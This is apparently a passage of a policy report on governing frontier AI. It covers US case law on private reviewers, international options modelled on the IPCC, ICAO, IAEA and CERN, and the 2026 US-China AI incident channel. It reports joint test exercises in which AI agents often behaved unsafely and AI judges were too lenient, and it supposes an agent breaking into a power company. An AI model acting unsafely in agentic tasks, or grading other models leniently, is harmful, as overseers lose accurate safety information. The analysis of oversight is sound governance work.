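Developers can voluntarily submit to almost any private reviewer. But if the law requires a company to pass review before selling its model, the reviewer is using government power, and the Constitution limits how far Congress can give that power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for the whole industry. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

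In a more recent example, Congress put a private authority in charge of racehorse safety and doping rules in 2020. A federal appeals court rejected the scheme in 2022, mainly because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules on policy grounds. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Appeals courts then upheld the rule-making system but continued to disagree about the authority's enforcement powers.

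The Supreme Court accepted fairly light supervision of a private company in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission uses the company to estimate how much money its telephone subsidies will need. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the estimate counts as approved. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the commission set the policy, could reject the estimates and kept the final decision.

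A private body needs closer government supervision when it punishes a company. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered that Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, be expelled. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was pending, FINRA accused it of further violations and began a fast-track case to expel it at once. Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion might destroy Alpine's business first. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and did not affect most of FINRA's powers. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

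The June draft's auditors would raise fewer problems under this case law, because they would report and recommend while the attorney general went to court. Hassabis's compulsory stage would need more government control. A federal agency should approve the tests and pass marks and be able to change them. It should also review a failed result before the model is kept off the market. To prevent a dangerous release in the meantime, Congress could let a government official briefly halt the release as soon as the private body reported a failure.

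Supervision by the SEC would make the body less independent of the president, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will.

The supervising agency would also need its own experts. If Larkfield, the invented developer, appealed a finding that its model could attack power grids, an official who could not understand the evidence would have to trust either the company or the private testers. For that reason, CAISI would be a better supervisor than the SEC. Its staff of about 30 could examine a few disputed failures a year much more thoroughly than six new models a month.

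## Could the review be done internationally?

An American agency or industry body that reviews American models has no duty to the people who use them in Britain or Kenya. An international body might have one, but proposals for such a body often mix four tasks: agreeing on the science, sharing tests, certifying national regulators and inspecting developers. The tasks need very different amounts of power, and each is modelled on a different existing organisation. Some people also want a joint laboratory, which would mainly do research.

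| Task | Usual model | How the model works | Position for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the science | Climate panel (IPCC) | Experts review published research and governments approve the summary | Two panels have published reports |
| Share tests | National measurement institutes | Laboratories measure the same thing and compare answers | A ten-member network has run at least three joint exercises |
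| Certify regulators | Civil aviation (ICAO) | Auditors check governments, and other countries act on the result | Proposal |
| Inspect developers | Nuclear inspection (IAEA) | Inspectors check declared material on site | Proposal |
| Share a laboratory | Particle physics (CERN) | Governments jointly pay for equipment and staff | Proposal |

### Agreeing on the science

The UN set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments picks the authors. The authors review published research and do no new research for the panel. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The reports can describe the likely effects of a policy but cannot recommend one. The last full assessment took nearly eight years, which would be too slow for AI.

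The International AI Safety Report is faster because governments do not approve its text. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD named people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide the final text. Britain's AISI ran the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports describe what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the methods for reducing them, without recommending policies.

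The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the secretary-general. The United States voted against the appointments. The members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company. The panel does not cover military AI and may not prescribe policy.

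The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world and found that hardly anyone checks whether they work. A fuller report is due in 2027.

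Although the panel is barred from prescribing policy, it can come close to making a recommendation. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* quotes the panel as finding that "stronger independent evaluation" and common standards "are needed". But the panel does not choose who should do the evaluating or what powers they should have.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This standard makes the report harder to dismiss, but it could delay a warning. If one laboratory found a new danger in an unreleased model, the panel might have to wait for others to confirm it, and neither panel has a right to see the model.

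#### Rigour or legitimacy?

Governments tend to ignore a report they had no part in, but if they can edit it, they may remove whatever embarrasses them. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise while the UN was still drafting its plan. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no current ties to industry or government, would write a yearly report, which a council of 40 countries would then approve.

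The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A country that disagreed with a passage could say so in a footnote but, unlike at the IPCC, could not block the passage on its own. The Oxford paper models the council on the governing boards of the aviation and nuclear agencies, which each have about 35 countries, and takes the two-thirds rule from the nuclear agency and the General Assembly.

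On a council of 40 members, it would take 27 votes to rewrite a finding and 14 to block the whole report. The 27-vote requirement should protect the experts from a few angry governments. The blocking threshold is more worrying, because countries that depend on American or Chinese technology might well muster 14 votes. Morse and colleagues also wanted the leading AI countries to sit on the council by custom, since their absence would damage its credibility.

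The UN gave its panel more independence. The 40 members serve as individuals, and no council of governments edits their report. This may reduce the panel's influence in Washington, though a seat on a council would not necessarily have won over an administration that opposes global AI regulation in general.

### Sharing tests

National measurement institutes, such as NIST, regularly measure the same object and compare their results. Under a 1999 arrangement, they accept one another's certificates for the kinds of measurement each has shown it can do. The AI institutes are at an early stage of something similar.

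The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

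Members ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a larger third one on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English and Telugu, and used other AI models to judge whether the agents behaved safely. People then checked those judgments.

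The agents did badly. The better one behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35%. The best scores were around 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation instead of agents, but the two exercises used different models and covered different subjects, so the size of the drop means little. The AI judges disagreed with the human checkers in 23% to 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on AI judges to save money would therefore tend to overestimate a model's safety.

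Britain led the other half, on hacking. Testers from AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia varied the settings on two open models. Doubling the amount of text the agents could write barely improved their results. But faults in the test software turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

These details matter if one country is to rely on another's results, because two institutes could test the same model honestly and reach different answers if one had buggy software. The network's first guidance on good practice, finished at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers choosing tests, keeping the settings comparable and getting a model to show its full ability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises a Canadian paper recommending that evaluators publish as much as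 they can but hold back sensitive material on weapons, hacking and jailbreaks. That material includes the tests that small countries would most like to borrow.

The third exercise used public tests, so it did not depend on special access to unreleased models. The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant. American participation would greatly increase capacity. In the earlier example of six reviews at once, CAISI alone could put five people on each model. If CAISI and AISI divided the work and accepted each other's findings, they could put about 22 on each.

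### Certifying national regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments instead of airlines. It sets safety standards, then checks whether each country has the laws, inspectors and licensing system to enforce them. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but its standards have force because other governments can bar airlines from a country with poor oversight.

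The United States does this with its own assessments against ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it judged that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet them. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, even if an individual airline was safe. Mexico changed its law and trained more inspectors, and the United States restored its rating in September 2023.

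Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a similar scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would work like this:

1. Participating states would agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state would license and inspect its own developers.
3. A new International AI Organization would audit the states and certify those that met the standards.
4. Certified states would refuse imports that contained AI, or relied on it in their supply chains, from uncertified ones. They might also stop selling them specialised chips.

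This avoids some of the hardest problems of an international inspectorate. No foreign official would need a developer's model weights, and a company would deal mainly with its own government. Countries would also have a strong reason to join, because staying out would hurt them more as more of their customers joined.

The trade penalty is harder to apply to AI than to aviation because an aircraft carries a registration mark, while a car part has no mark showing which AI model helped design it. There is also little agreement yet on what a good AI regulator should require, whereas ICAO could build on decades of experience with accidents.

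The larger problem is that in late 2026 the United States would probably fail the audit, because no federal law requires developers to submit models for review. Other members would then have to shut out American software and much else. Few could afford to, and the United States would retaliate. The scheme could put pressure on a small country that wanted to attract careless developers, but it could not force the United States to regulate its own developers.

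### Inspecting developers

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems and restrict their use. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea the following month.

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. A country under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors visit, weigh and sample the material, seal containers, and install cameras. They compare what they find with the country's records to check whether anything is missing. For plutonium, the agency uses a threshold of 8 kilograms, roughly enough to make a bomb. Under an additional agreement that many countries have accepted, inspectors can also visit undeclared places and take dust samples. The agency's board can report a country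 that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot itself stop the violation.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material, which is scarce, difficult to make and detectable in tiny traces. A model's weights can be copied onto ordinary storage devices without changing the original, and the copy gives off no radiation. An inspector could count every approved copy correctly and still miss an unapproved one. AI also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium, because nobody knows the smallest amount of computing that could produce a dangerous model, and that amount falls as methods improve.

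Most proposals therefore rely on monitoring chips. Advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, and large clusters of them need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the training it describes could have produced the snapshots. This might expose a false declaration without inspectors having to watch the whole run. But the chips would need trustworthy software, and inspectors would have to know where most of the chips were.

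A threshold low enough to catch secret training would also catch many harmless computers. ControlAI, the campaign group that favours licensing, would require a licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which is the capacity of only about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre at that limit would take more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which ControlAI would require a licence to train a model. The low limit makes sense if a developer might split its training among many sites, but it would give inspectors far more places to visit.

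The politics may be even less favourable. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty puts the heaviest inspection duties on countries without nuclear weapons and mostly exempts the five it recognises as having them. An AI inspectorate would have to focus on the most powerful countries, where the frontier developers are. Cold War arms control is a closer comparison. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both governments accepted this because each got something it wanted from the other, and missiles are easy to recognise.

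### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that none of them would build alone. Twelve governments founded it in 1954, and members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) considers an "AI Safety Project" of this kind. It would give safety researchers large computers and access to companies' most advanced models. Its results could help every national committee, and small countries could send people there to learn to test models. But the paper acknowledges that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, and that companies might refuse to hand over their models for security reasons.

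Some people want a joint laboratory to build the most dangerous systems as well as study them. Ian Hogarth described such a plan in 2023, shortly before he began leading the taskforce that became AISI. Researchers would work in a single, highly secure facility, and governments would forbid the same work elsewhere. This could end the race between companies if every important government enforced the ban.

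A safety laboratory is much more practical. Governments already jointly fund CERN, which costs more than a billion Swiss francs a year, over ten times AISI's budget. But CERN had no commercial competitors. An AI laboratory would have to recruit from companies that pay far more, and could not publish everything it learned.

### What could a body do without the United States or China?

Almost every frontier developer is in the United States or China, and so are most of the computers used for AI. An international body that neither country joined could still do useful work, but it could examine only what companies sell, publish or volunteer.

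Its members could pool the tests that each can already run alone on models that are sold or free to download. They could divide this work by language, as the network did, and share the cost of staff. They could also keep a shared register of incidents in their countries. If several countries saw similar attacks in the same week, they might recognise a faulty agent that each alone would have mistaken for an ordinary hacker.

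An international body would have some influence because its members could control access to their customers. The EU already uses its market to impose duties on foreign developers, and a larger group of countries could demand the same test results before any member allowed a model on sale. That would not reveal a model that a company used only at home. A developer might also release later in those countries, or not at all.

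Interest in a stronger body is growing. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 countries signed a letter asking members to explore an international institution that would govern AI. But President Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*). China prefers its own partnerships. Asia Times reports that at its conference in Shanghai in July, China agreed to cooperate on AI with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South.

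France tried to involve companies directly. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and seven firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral, to support independent assessments and better incident reports. The developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, which makes a common certificate less likely.

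### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI", for "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

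America and China had talked before with little result. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The talks took place alongside trade negotiations, which gave them senior attention but left economic officials in charge.

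Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, compared the channel to the Cold War "red phone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that link, a teleprinter, in 1963 because their messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI channel could prevent misunderstandings. For example, if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government would currently know how to reassure the other.

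A phone line alone would not solve that. The developer would have to notice the break-in and tell its government, whose officials would have to decide whether it was serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report incidents. China has had general rules on reporting serious cyber incidents since November 2025. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate reports but has named no penalty for failing to report.

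The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident shows what a firmer arrangement could look like. Countries adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to warn its neighbours if an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border, and lists what the warning must contain. The Soviet Union had said nothing about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. An AI agent may leave no trace that points to its country of origin, so an affected country would depend even more on an honest warning.

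#### What followed

The September statements left the basic terms open, and in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. He also expected the two governments to compare methods of testing models before release. That comparison would be more useful to CAISI than a hotline.

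Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. Xinhua's account was vaguer, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Inspectors would have nothing to check, since only the US side has described the agreement.

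udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Neither announcement mentioned two of the main disputes, chip exports and the copying of American models through distillation.

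### Do national bodies have to come first?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* reaches a similar conclusion but is more ambitious. It proposes turning the national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that could license developers and shut down models.

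The history of older organisations mostly supports this order. National aviation regulators existed before ICAO, which still depends on them. Even the IAEA, the model for people who want international control, requires countries under full safeguards to run their own systems for tracking nuclear material, and its inspectors start from those records. National law is also the only easy way to force a company to admit inspectors.

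The opposite worry is that national bodies will compete to be quicker and more lenient, because a regulator that delays its country's best model may give a rival country more sales and a military advantage. Shipping has long had a similar problem, with owners registering their ships in countries with low taxes and weak inspection. In 1982 a group of European governments responded by agreeing to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in their ports.

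Few AI regulators have powers they could choose to enforce leniently, so there is little evidence yet of them competing to be lenient. Competition between countries seems instead to discourage governments from creating those powers. Trump defends light rules as necessary for American dominance, and one explanation for Britain's lack of an AI bill is fear of losing access to American models. Waiting for strong national bodies before setting up an international review could therefore delay it indefinitely.

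The United States can require incident reports and short reviews whatever China does, because they take developers so little time. But a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, which ControlAI also wants, would slow a country's developers so much that neither government is likely to adopt it alone.

For a rule that costly, Congress could pass the law but delay its start until China had a comparable rule and American officials could check that Chinese companies obeyed it. The Chinese government could do the same. Each government would then have a reason to negotiate, since accepting the limit could slow its rival too. But the condition would give China a veto over part of American safety law, so Congress should not attach it to rules on incident reports or ordinary testing.
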